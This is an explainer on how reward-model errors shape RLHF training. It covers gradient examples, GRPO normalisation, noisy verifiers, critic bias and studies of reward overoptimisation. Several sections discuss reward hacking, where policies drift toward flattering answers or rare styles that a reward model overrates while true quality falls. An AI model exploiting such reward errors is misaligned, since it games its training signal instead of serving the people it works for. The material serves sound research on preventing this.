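Suppose a policy can give only three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Their true rewards are 0.6, 0 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number per response, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing by the sum. The gradient for each logit is then

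π_i · ( r_i − average reward )

With the true rewards, the average is 0.4, so the gradient for A is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.10. The last column of the table shows how fast the true reward changes at the start of training, per unit of step size:

| Scores for A, B, C | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Gradient for C | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0, 1 (correct) | 0.10 | −0.16 | 0.06 | +0.039 |
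| 0.6, 0.8, 1 (B overrated) | −0.06 | 0.032 | 0.028 | −0.009 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 1 (B slightly overrated) | 0.06 | −0.112 | 0.052 | +0.027 |
| 0, 0, 1 (A underrated) | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.09 | +0.007 |

When the reward model gives B a score of 0.8, it still ranks C first and orders two of the three pairs correctly. Best-of-n sampling with a large n would return C almost every time. But the average score rises to 0.72, which makes A's advantage negative and B's positive. Training then moves probability from A, a fairly good response, to B, a worthless one, and the true reward falls at first. With exact gradients and enough time, the policy would still end up at C, because C has the highest score, but real training runs stop much earlier.

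*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a simpler way to predict the initial change in true reward. The method multiplies each response's advantage under the learned reward by its advantage under the true reward, then averages the products over the policy's responses. In this example, the result is 0.12 for the correct scores and −0.008 when B scores 0.8. Outside an experiment, a stronger model or a person has to substitute for the true reward.

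### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises. The familiar harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one, which leads to reward hacking. The paper also identifies a less obvious one, scoring a bad response above the policy's average but below the best response. The policy can then spend a long time near the bad response, even though the reward model ranks the best one first. B's score of 0.8 is an error of this second kind.

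An error in a response's score is usually benign if the score stays below the policy's initial average. If response B is wrongly scored 0.2, it keeps losing probability and the true reward still rises, though more slowly than with correct scores. Shang and colleagues used this idea to design a measure of reward model accuracy that ignores such errors.

Errors on very unlikely responses also do little harm, because the gradient multiplies each response's advantage by its probability. If a response has a probability of 0.001, an error of 1 in its score changes each logit's gradient by at most 0.001. Shang and colleagues proved that two policies stay close if their rewards differ only on responses with a low enough initial probability. However, the required probability shrinks exponentially with training time, so the guarantee covers only short runs. In their units, with feature vectors of length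 1, extending training from time 1 to time 2 makes the required probability about 22,000 times smaller.

A beneficial error helps later in training by keeping the policy from settling on a mediocre response. If the reward model gives A a score of 0 instead of 0.6, only C becomes more likely, and its probability grows about 1.8 times as fast as it does with correct scores. The true reward rises more slowly at first, because the policy also moves away from A, which was fairly good. No error can make the true reward rise faster than correct scores do on the first small step, because the true reward's gradient is by definition the direction of steepest increase.

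### When a mediocre response stalls training

Shang and colleagues proved that the delay from a mediocre response can be arbitrarily long. Their theorem compares training on the true reward with training on a learned reward that is identical except that it gives the mediocre response the lowest score. It assumes:

- one prompt, a finite set of responses, and a softmax policy in which changing one response's logit does not affect the others
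- exact gradients, very small steps and no KL penalty
- one best response, one mediocre response with a positive reward, and other responses that all have the same reward of zero or less
- a very low initial probability for the best response, and a total probability for the bad ones of roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the mediocre response's reward.

Under these conditions, the mediocre response starts with most of the probability and has a positive advantage. Its logit grows much faster than the best response's because the gradient multiplies each advantage by the response's probability. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response until almost every sample gets the same reward and the gradient nearly vanishes. If p is the best response's initial probability, the time needed to reach a near-optimal reward is at least on the order of p^(−14/13). If the mediocre response instead has the lowest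 score, the time needed is at most on the order of 1/p.

The difference between these times grows without limit as p shrinks, but the ratio the theorem guarantees grows very slowly. Making p a million times smaller multiplies the ratio by only about 2.9. The conditions on the starting policy are also strict. For true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the mediocre response must start with a probability of at least 92 per cent and the best one with less than about one in a million. The example with A, B and C is far outside this range, so it illustrates the mechanism but not the theorem.

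In simulations with those three reward values, Shang and colleagues saw the predicted pattern. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre response when that response scored 0.8, but moved directly to the best one when the mediocre response scored −1. The difference between the two cases grew as the best response's initial probability fell. They found similar trends when they estimated gradients from samples.

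How far this applies to language models depends on how similar the responses are, because raising the probability of one response in a neural network also raises that of similar ones. Shang and colleagues proved that a mediocre response delays training less when its features resemble those of the best response, and that giving it a mediocre score may even be necessary for reaching the best response. The delay is worse when the features point in opposite directions. A decent essay probably has much in common with an excellent one, so deliberately underrating decent essays would be a risky way to speed up training.

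Another experiment tested partial credit with rewards that a program could check. Qwen3-1.7B had to satisfy two constraints in each response. Partial credit gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, while the all-or-nothing reward gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, whereas the policy could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were similarly hard, both rewards tended to work well. In some other cases, partial credit worked where the all-or-nothing reward failed, so starting difficulty alone does not determine which reward to use. The same choice arises for rubrics that give partial marks, although the experiment did not include them.

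### Reward variance and flat objectives

A covariance cannot be larger than the product of the two standard deviations. The length of the policy gradient therefore has an upper limit:

length of gradient ≤ √Var( r̂ ) · √E[ ‖∇ log π_θ‖² ]

The reward variance, Var(r̂), measures how much the learned reward varies across the policy's responses to one prompt. When it is close to zero, the objective is nearly flat and training barely changes the policy, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly.

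Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a limit on training speed. For the very small steps they analyse, the time needed to raise the expected reward, whether learned or true, by a fixed amount is at least on the order of Var(r̂)^(−1/3), where the variance is averaged over the training prompts. A thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly.

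For policies with a separate logit for each response, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This can happen when the accurate model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write, while the inaccurate one gives a much higher score to a single good response. Because reward variance depends on which responses the policy is likely to write, the best reward model for one policy can be nearly useless for another.

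Their main experiment used RLOO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with ArmoRM as the gold model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs from the policy itself and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. All the reward models, including the gold model, were normalised to the same overall scale. The table shows some of them:

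| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold model raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the gold model itself. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell.

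After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the rise in gold score was 0.83. The correlation for accuracy, averaged over both kinds of responses, was −0.40, and for a combination of variance and accuracy it was 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship with accuracy varies between sets of reward models.

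High variance helps only if the reward model is reasonably accurate. In a second experiment, the researchers trained several policies against four public reward models. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in learned reward, but it did not produce the largest rise in gold score. The reward model that raised the gold score most differed between policies.

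Beneficial errors do not work by raising the initial variance. In the example, giving A a score of 0 lowers the variance from 0.12 to 0.09. The same is true in Shang and colleagues' theorem, where the true reward starts with the higher variance. Training on the true reward is slow because the variance collapses once the policy concentrates on the mediocre response.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

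GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes much of the link between reward variance and the size of the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the effect for rewards of 0 or 1. If a share p of a group's responses is correct, the standard deviation is σ = √( p(1 − p) ), and the updates are

with division: σ · (average ∇ log π_θ of correct responses − average of incorrect ones)
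without division: σ² · (the same difference)

Suppose the difference in brackets has the same length for two prompts, one with half of its responses correct and the other with 5 per cent. The division reduces the ratio of the first prompt's update to the second's from 5.3 to 2.3. It also changes the objective. With large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of p, so a small gain in p counts for more on prompts where the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

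When a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem, all eight responses in a group receive the same reward 66 per cent of the time, which leaves GRPO without a signal. Bay and Yearick estimated that this would happen to 44 per cent of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 mathematics problems with measured success rates.

With continuous scores, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small errors as well as small differences in quality. When B scores 0.8 in the example, the learned reward's standard deviation is 0.13, and the misleading gradient is about a third as long as the correct one. Dividing each gradient by the standard deviation of its reward makes the two almost equally long, and makes the true reward fall about 7.5 times as fast.

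*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a language model learned to recommend items, and its reward for each item was the share of people who had named it. The division could make one person's vote out of 40 count as much as all 40. One training run with this reward diverged, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. A run with a different model and a control on length stayed stable, so the division was probably not the only cause.

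Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also apply to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt's sampled responses. This division can make update sizes more even across prompts, but it adds no information about which responses are better. If the reward model gives the likely responses nearly equal rewards, much of what the division enlarges may be error.

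### Random errors in right-or-wrong rewards

Errors that strike at random are less harmful than errors tied to features of the response. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, analyse a checker that accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ⁻. The average reward r̃ that a response receives is

E[ r̃ ] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · r*

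The constant ρ⁺ drops out of the gradient, which leaves the true gradient multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With error rates of 10 and 20 per cent, the gradient points in the same direction but is 70 per cent as long. If the two rates add up to more than 1, the gradient points in the opposite direction.

GRPO also multiplies the gradient by the standard deviation of the true rewards divided by that of the noisy ones. With the same error rates, 70 per cent of the gradient remains for a prompt that the policy gets right half the time, but only 45 per cent for one it gets right 5 per cent of the time. Random errors raise the standard deviation most where the true rewards hardly vary, so GRPO weakens the gradient most on the hardest and easiest prompts.

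A shorter gradient matters because the KL penalty does not shrink with it. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that the policy settles at a lower success rate than it would without the errors. They propose estimating the two rates on a labelled sample and replacing the reward with

( r̃ − ρ⁺ ) / ( 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ )

which equals the true reward on average. This restores the expected gradient for Dr. GRPO. GRPO would cancel the change when it divided by the standard deviation, so for GRPO they also estimate what the standard deviation would be without the errors.

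They first tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by flipping correct labels at random. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with Dr. GRPO reached 74.3 per cent accuracy without these errors. With error rates of 10 and 20 per cent, it reached 69.4 per cent without the correction and 71.2 per cent with it. With error rates of 40 and 50 per cent, it reached 48.4 per cent without the correction and 56.3 per cent with it.

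The correction uses the same two error rates for every prompt, so for Dr. GRPO it multiplies all advantages by a constant. Raising the learning rate and lowering the KL penalty by the same factor would have the same effect. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better balance between reward and penalty, which developers could find by ordinary tuning. This might also explain why a 1-billion-parameter Llama model did better with corrected noisy rewards (71.0 per cent) than with perfect ones (65.7 per cent).

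They then used real reward models for mathematics, converting the scores into verdicts of right or wrong:

| Reward model | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ | Llama accuracy, uncorrected | Llama accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |

The correction helped with both, but AceMath produced the weaker policy even though the theory predicts that it should preserve more of the gradient. The Qwen3 model showed the same pattern. This is probably because the theory assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass, whereas a real reward model may favour particular styles or mistakes. It makes the same error each time it sees the same response, so the error can covary with ∇ log π_θ and change the gradient's direction. The rates were also estimated partly on answers corrupted by changing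 numbers, which may not resemble the policy's own mistakes.

*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that averaging over more samples reduces the noise in a policy gradient but not the bias from a wrong reward.

### Errors in the value critic

*Limite 1B* (2026) derives the advantage for a language model with λ = 1 and no discounting as R − V_φ(s_t). The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors make individual updates noisier but do not change the average update.

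Below λ = 1, the advantage also includes predictions made after the token, and those depend on which token the policy chose. Let u(s) = V_φ(s) − V(s) be the critic's error. Substituting it into generalised advantage estimation, without discounting, adds

−u(s_t) + (1 − λ) · [ u(s_{t+1}) + λ u(s_{t+2}) + λ² u(s_{t+3}) + … ]

to the advantage. The term −u(s_t) cancels on average, like any baseline. The bracket does not cancel if some tokens lead to text that the critic overrates. The result is another covariance, this time between ∇ log π_θ for a token and the critic's later errors. The policy learns to write text that the critic overrates, much as it learns to write text that the reward model overrates.

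An error in the critic distorts the advantage much more if it lasts for many tokens. Suppose two possible next tokens are equally good, but the critic overrates what follows one of them by 0.2. If λ is 0.95 and the error lasts for one token, it raises the overrated token's advantage by 0.01. If it lasts for 20 tokens, it raises the advantage by 0.13. Critics tend to make long-lasting errors because their input barely changes from one token to the next.

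Unlike a constant error in the reward model, a constant error in the critic does harm, because the value after the last token is fixed at zero and doesn't share the error. Suppose the critic overrates every unfinished response by 0.3. With λ = 0.95, the advantage of a token followed by 20 more is then 0.19 higher than that of a token that ends the response, even if both lead to the same reward, so the policy learns to keep writing. A critic that underrates every unfinished response pushes the policy to stop early.

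*SeeUPO* (2026) gives an upper limit on the bias in the advantage, equal to the critic's largest error multiplied by

(1 + γ − 2γλ) / (1 − γλ)

With a discount factor γ below 1, this factor falls to 1 as λ approaches 1, and the remaining error is the baseline's own, which cancels in the gradient. With γ = 1, the usual setting in RLHF, the factor is 2 for every λ below 1. The formula allows for endlessly long responses, in which even λ = 0.999 eventually replaces nearly all of the final reward with predictions. For a real response, the bias depends on both λ and the response's length. Venkatraman and colleagues tried a λ of about 0.99989, chosen so that the first token of an 8,192-token response keeps 40 per cent of the final reward's signal. They found the results highly sensitive to λ in this narrow range and used λ = 1 for their main experiments.

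Even an exact critic is not quite the best baseline for reducing noise. Han and Hu show that the best single baseline for a prompt is the average reward, with more weight on responses that have a larger ∇ log π_θ. In the example with A, B and C, this baseline is 0.43, while the plain average is 0.40. The gap could be wider for language models, because longer responses tend to have larger gradients and often score differently from short ones.

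### What clipping and normalisation change

These results are exact when the policy being updated is the one that generated the responses. When PPO or GRPO takes further steps on the same batch, clipping stops constant offsets from cancelling out.

Suppose two responses each had a probability of 0.5 when the policy generated the batch, and now have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.6 and 0.4. If the program uses these ratios, adding 1 to both rewards leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If it clips them to between 0.8 and 1.2, adding 1 shifts the expected gradient for the first response's logit by −0.20. Han and Hu prove that subtracting the group's mean reward removes this bias when the program clips one ratio for the whole response. Some bias generally remains when each token has its own ratio, as in PPO and GRPO. To correct this, they also subtract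 the average clipped gradient at each token.

PPO's clipping also depends on the sign of the advantage, so a wrong baseline can bias the update even at λ = 1. If the reward is 1 and the critic predicts 1.1 instead of 0.8, the advantage changes from +0.2 to −0.1. On the first step after sampling, such errors cancel on average. On later steps, clipping stops the update at a different probability ratio for tokens with negative advantages than for those with positive ones, so the errors no longer cancel exactly.

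Many PPO implementations divide all the advantages in a batch by their standard deviation. Every prompt gets the same divisor, so the direction of the update stays the same, whereas GRPO's separate divisor for each prompt can change it. A poor critic increases the spread of the advantages, which makes the divisor larger and the step smaller.

Clipping does not protect the policy from errors in the reward itself. When El Mansouri and colleagues trained with noisy rewards, clipping made the updates more stable but did not remove the bias from false positives and false negatives.

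## What happens when a policy is optimised hard against a learned reward

A single update carries only a little of the reward model's error into the policy, but over a long training run the policy moves towards the responses that score highest, and many of these score highly because the reward model overrates them. The learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward usually rises, levels off and then falls.

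### Why the highest scores mislead

Suppose that the true reward and the reward model's error are independent across the responses to a prompt, and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner in best-of-16 sampling then has an average learned reward of about 2.5 but an average true reward of only 1.25. The other half of its score is error, because a response is more likely to come top if its error is positive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for this case:

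E[ r* | r̂ ] = r̂ · Var(r*) / ( Var(r*) + Var(e) )

where e is the error. A higher score still predicts a better response, so errors of this kind lead to disappointing results but never make the policy worse.

The true reward can fall if the errors favour a particular kind of response. Suppose a policy starts out equally likely to give a useless answer, a good one or a flattering one. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.3, but the reward model scores them 0, 0.8 and 1. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective is

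π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r̂(x, y) / β )

and a weaker penalty has this effect:

| β | KL from the start | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

At first, the policy improves mainly by giving up the useless answer, which both rewards rank last. Once it has almost stopped giving that answer, it can score higher only by replacing good answers with flattering ones. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar geometric explanation and reports the same rise and fall in a wide range of simulated environments. Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

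Real reward models can have equally simple faults. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI observed the decline directly by training policies against an early reward model with KL penalties of different strengths and having annotators compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the annotators' preferences.

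### The gold-model experiments of 2022

Tracing the whole curve with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score.

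They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The rise in gold score, R, followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. A larger a makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger b makes it start falling sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, with a height of a²/4b. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small amounts of training.

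Best-of-n has a KL divergence that developers can calculate without measuring anything. Let u be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given response. For a random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of this density over the chosen responses gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). The table applies the best-of-n curve with invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.2:

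| n | KL (nats) | d | Rise in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve peaks at an n of about 1,400 and is so flat there that a somewhat larger n does little harm.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The formula describes an average over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much more erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter reward model ranked the responses, the best of 10 was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a higher learned reward but a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold score was slightly higher than that of "A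 sponge".

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against learned reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, as the reward model grew, the constant a stayed about the same and b fell. In best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. If a stays fixed, halving b doubles the height of the best-of-n peak and moves it to four times the KL. Gao and colleagues suggest that b mostly reflects how the reward model fails on text unlike its training data, although they did not test this separately.

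More comparisons also raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold score, but using four times as many distinct comparisons raised it substantially.

The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but both peaked at almost the same KL. Raychev and colleagues saw a clearer effect of policy size in their creative writing runs with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion one at about step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of the 460 steps. They compared the peaks by training step instead of KL, so the two findings may be compatible.

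In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At any given KL divergence from the initial policy, policies trained with a penalty had a higher learned reward than those trained without one, but no higher gold score. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

### How the ceiling rises with more data

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one based on a simplified model of the problem. Each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The policy can use M comparisons and can move at most K nats from a base policy that has no information about the rewards. The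 rise in true reward, Δ, then has an upper limit:

Δ ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The proof derives the two limits separately. The limit from K uses a general inequality: the average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Let f be t times the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the mean, where t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the logarithm is then at most t²σ²/2, so

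t·Δ ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

M limits the expected gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average at most 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the mean. The policy therefore cannot do better than picking the best of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution, which has an expected gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

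Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this limit. They rank √(2M) responses by comparing every pair, and the policy picks the highest-ranked response from a random subset small enough for its KL budget. Since log √(2M) is half of log 2M, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and M are large. Noisy labels do not change the form of the law.

That factor leaves the best KL budget uncertain. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the construction stops benefiting from extra KL at about 6.7 nats, while the upper limit allows gains until KL reaches 13.3 nats. Best-of-n sampling reaches these budgets with about 2,100 and 1.6 million responses.

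The law predicts that true reward will level off rather than fall. Its proof assumes that the reward model gives every response its expected true reward given the comparisons, and optimising against such a model cannot lower the expected true reward. Real reward models do not meet this assumption, so the law describes how high true reward can peak but not what happens afterwards.

To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts, they ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score. They also reweighted the sampled responses by exp(r̂/β), which approximates an ideal KL-penalised policy.

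For the smallest reward model, with noise-free labels and best-of-n, a curve proportional to √(log M) plus a constant explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score. Curves based on log M, √M and M explained 99.0, 80.3 and 57.1 per cent. Across ten combinations of model size, label noise and optimisation method, the √(log M) curve explained between 94.7 and 99.2 per cent. The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They favour √(log M) over log M for the two larger models with noise-free labels, but the two curves fit about equally well for the smallest.

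Under this law, adding data soon does little to raise the ceiling. A hundredfold increase, from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons, multiplies √(log M) by √(12.6/8.0), which raises the ceiling by only about 25 per cent. This calculation ignores p and the constant in the fitted curves, so it isn't a measured gain. If p were 0.01, the same increase in data would raise the theoretical limit by about 45 per cent.

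Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts, and extra comparisons on the same prompts might help less. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies or use human labels.

### Low test error with a bad policy

The four-response example from Zhu and colleagues showed that a reward model can fit well and still lead to a bad policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies more generally when low test error guarantees low regret, meaning that the policy's true reward is close to the best possible. The paper measures test error as the average gap between learned and true reward on the training distribution, relative to the range of the true reward.

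If the training distribution gives every response some probability, a small enough test error guarantees low regret. But the error must shrink in proportion to the probability of the rarest response, and language models can write so many responses that no realistic reward model could meet this condition.

A fixed test error ε does not guarantee a good policy if some bad policy uses only responses whose total probability in the training distribution is below ε. A reward model could greatly overrate those responses and score all others correctly. Its test error would still be low, but the policy that maximises its scores would be the bad one.

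Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for RLHF with a KL penalty, provided every prompt has a bad response that the reference model is unlikely enough to write. Suppose ordinary responses have a true reward of 1 and the reward model scores them correctly, but it gives a score of 2 to a rare kind of response whose true reward is 0. If the reference model writes the rare kind once in 1,000 responses, the average error is only 0.002. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the rare kind by exp(10), or about 22,000, and writes it 96 per cent of the time. The average true reward falls from almost 1 to 0.04.

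In a post about the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that writes harmful answers with every space replaced by a cat emoji. Developers could add examples of that style to the training data, but there are many other unusual styles. If the test error is ε and at least 1/ε bad policies have no responses in common, no training distribution can cover them all well enough to guarantee low regret. At a test error of 1 per cent, that threshold is 100 policies.

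These worst-case theorems show that a bad reward model with low test error exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. A neural network that has learned to penalise harmful answers in plain English will probably also penalise many harmful answers written in unusual styles. Fluri describes the results as weak evidence that current alignment methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

### When a KL penalty cannot help

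Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail to prevent over-optimisation if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high learned reward while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, such a policy earns hardly more true reward than the starting policy.

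The policy can raise its average score with little KL divergence by very rarely giving a response with an enormous score. Suppose the probability that a response scores above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Moving one thousandth of the policy's probability to responses that score above 1,000 raises the average score by about 1.5 and adds only 0.013 nats of KL divergence. Moving one millionth to responses that score above one million gives the same gain for less than 0.0001 nats. If the scores instead followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, moving one thousandth to responses above 1,000 would add about 500 nats, so a KL penalty would prevent it.

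Kwa and colleagues get the opposite result when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. As the penalty weakens, the true reward of the best policy rises without limit, provided the true reward has no upper bound. Without independence, this result can fail even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, true rewards follow a normal distribution and only middling responses have errors. If those errors vary more widely than the true rewards, almost all of the very highest-scoring responses are middling.

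The researchers also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that the 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one for 1 per cent of responses would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails therefore probably do not explain the falls that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think a more likely cause is that the errors depend on the true reward, as in the example with flattering answers. But they could measure only the scores, not the errors, and a stronger search might have found more extreme scores.

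### The same rise and fall in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it overoptimises too. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL increased, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak KL constraints, the win rate often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

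Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n curve. The results therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't show which formula is right.

The cause may differ from that in ordinary RLHF. The DPO loss depends only on responses in the dataset, so it does not determine the probabilities of other responses. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, in which two annotators disagree about which of the first two is better. If the reference model gives all three the same probability, the loss is smallest whenever the first two are equally likely. They could each have a probability of one half, or they could share a tiny probability equally while the third response, which no one has judged, gets the rest.

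A weaker constraint does not always push the policy past its peak. When Raychev and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.002 in online DPO, the peak gold score rose from 357 to 1,122 Elo, and the smallest β gave the best result. Those runs may have been too short for the gold score to start falling.

### How well a gold model stands in for people

The argument for gold models is an analogy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likens a small reward model that imitates a large one to a large reward model that imitates people, whose judgements are more complex still. The analogy makes it reasonable to expect a curve of the same shape when the labels come from people, but gives much less reason to expect the peak at the same KL.

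Gold models also make errors. The one in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reached 75.2 per cent accuracy on held-out human preferences. That may be near the limit set by disagreement between annotators, but it was measured on responses in an existing dataset, and a heavily optimised policy writes more unusual ones. A fall in gold score on those unusual responses could partly be the gold model's own error. A gold model may also make the same errors as the reward models it is used to train, and so miss failures that a person would notice.

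The most direct comparison of human and simulated preferences comes from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which used both for training and evaluation. With human preferences, the win rate rose and then fell as optimisation continued. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the preferences, the win rate did not fall, even though its choices matched those of the majority of annotators 65 per cent of the time, almost as often as another person's did (66 per cent). This simulation also put best-of-1,024 well ahead of PPO, whereas with human feedback PPO won 55.1 per cent of comparisons against a reference model and best-of-1,024 won 50.7 per cent.

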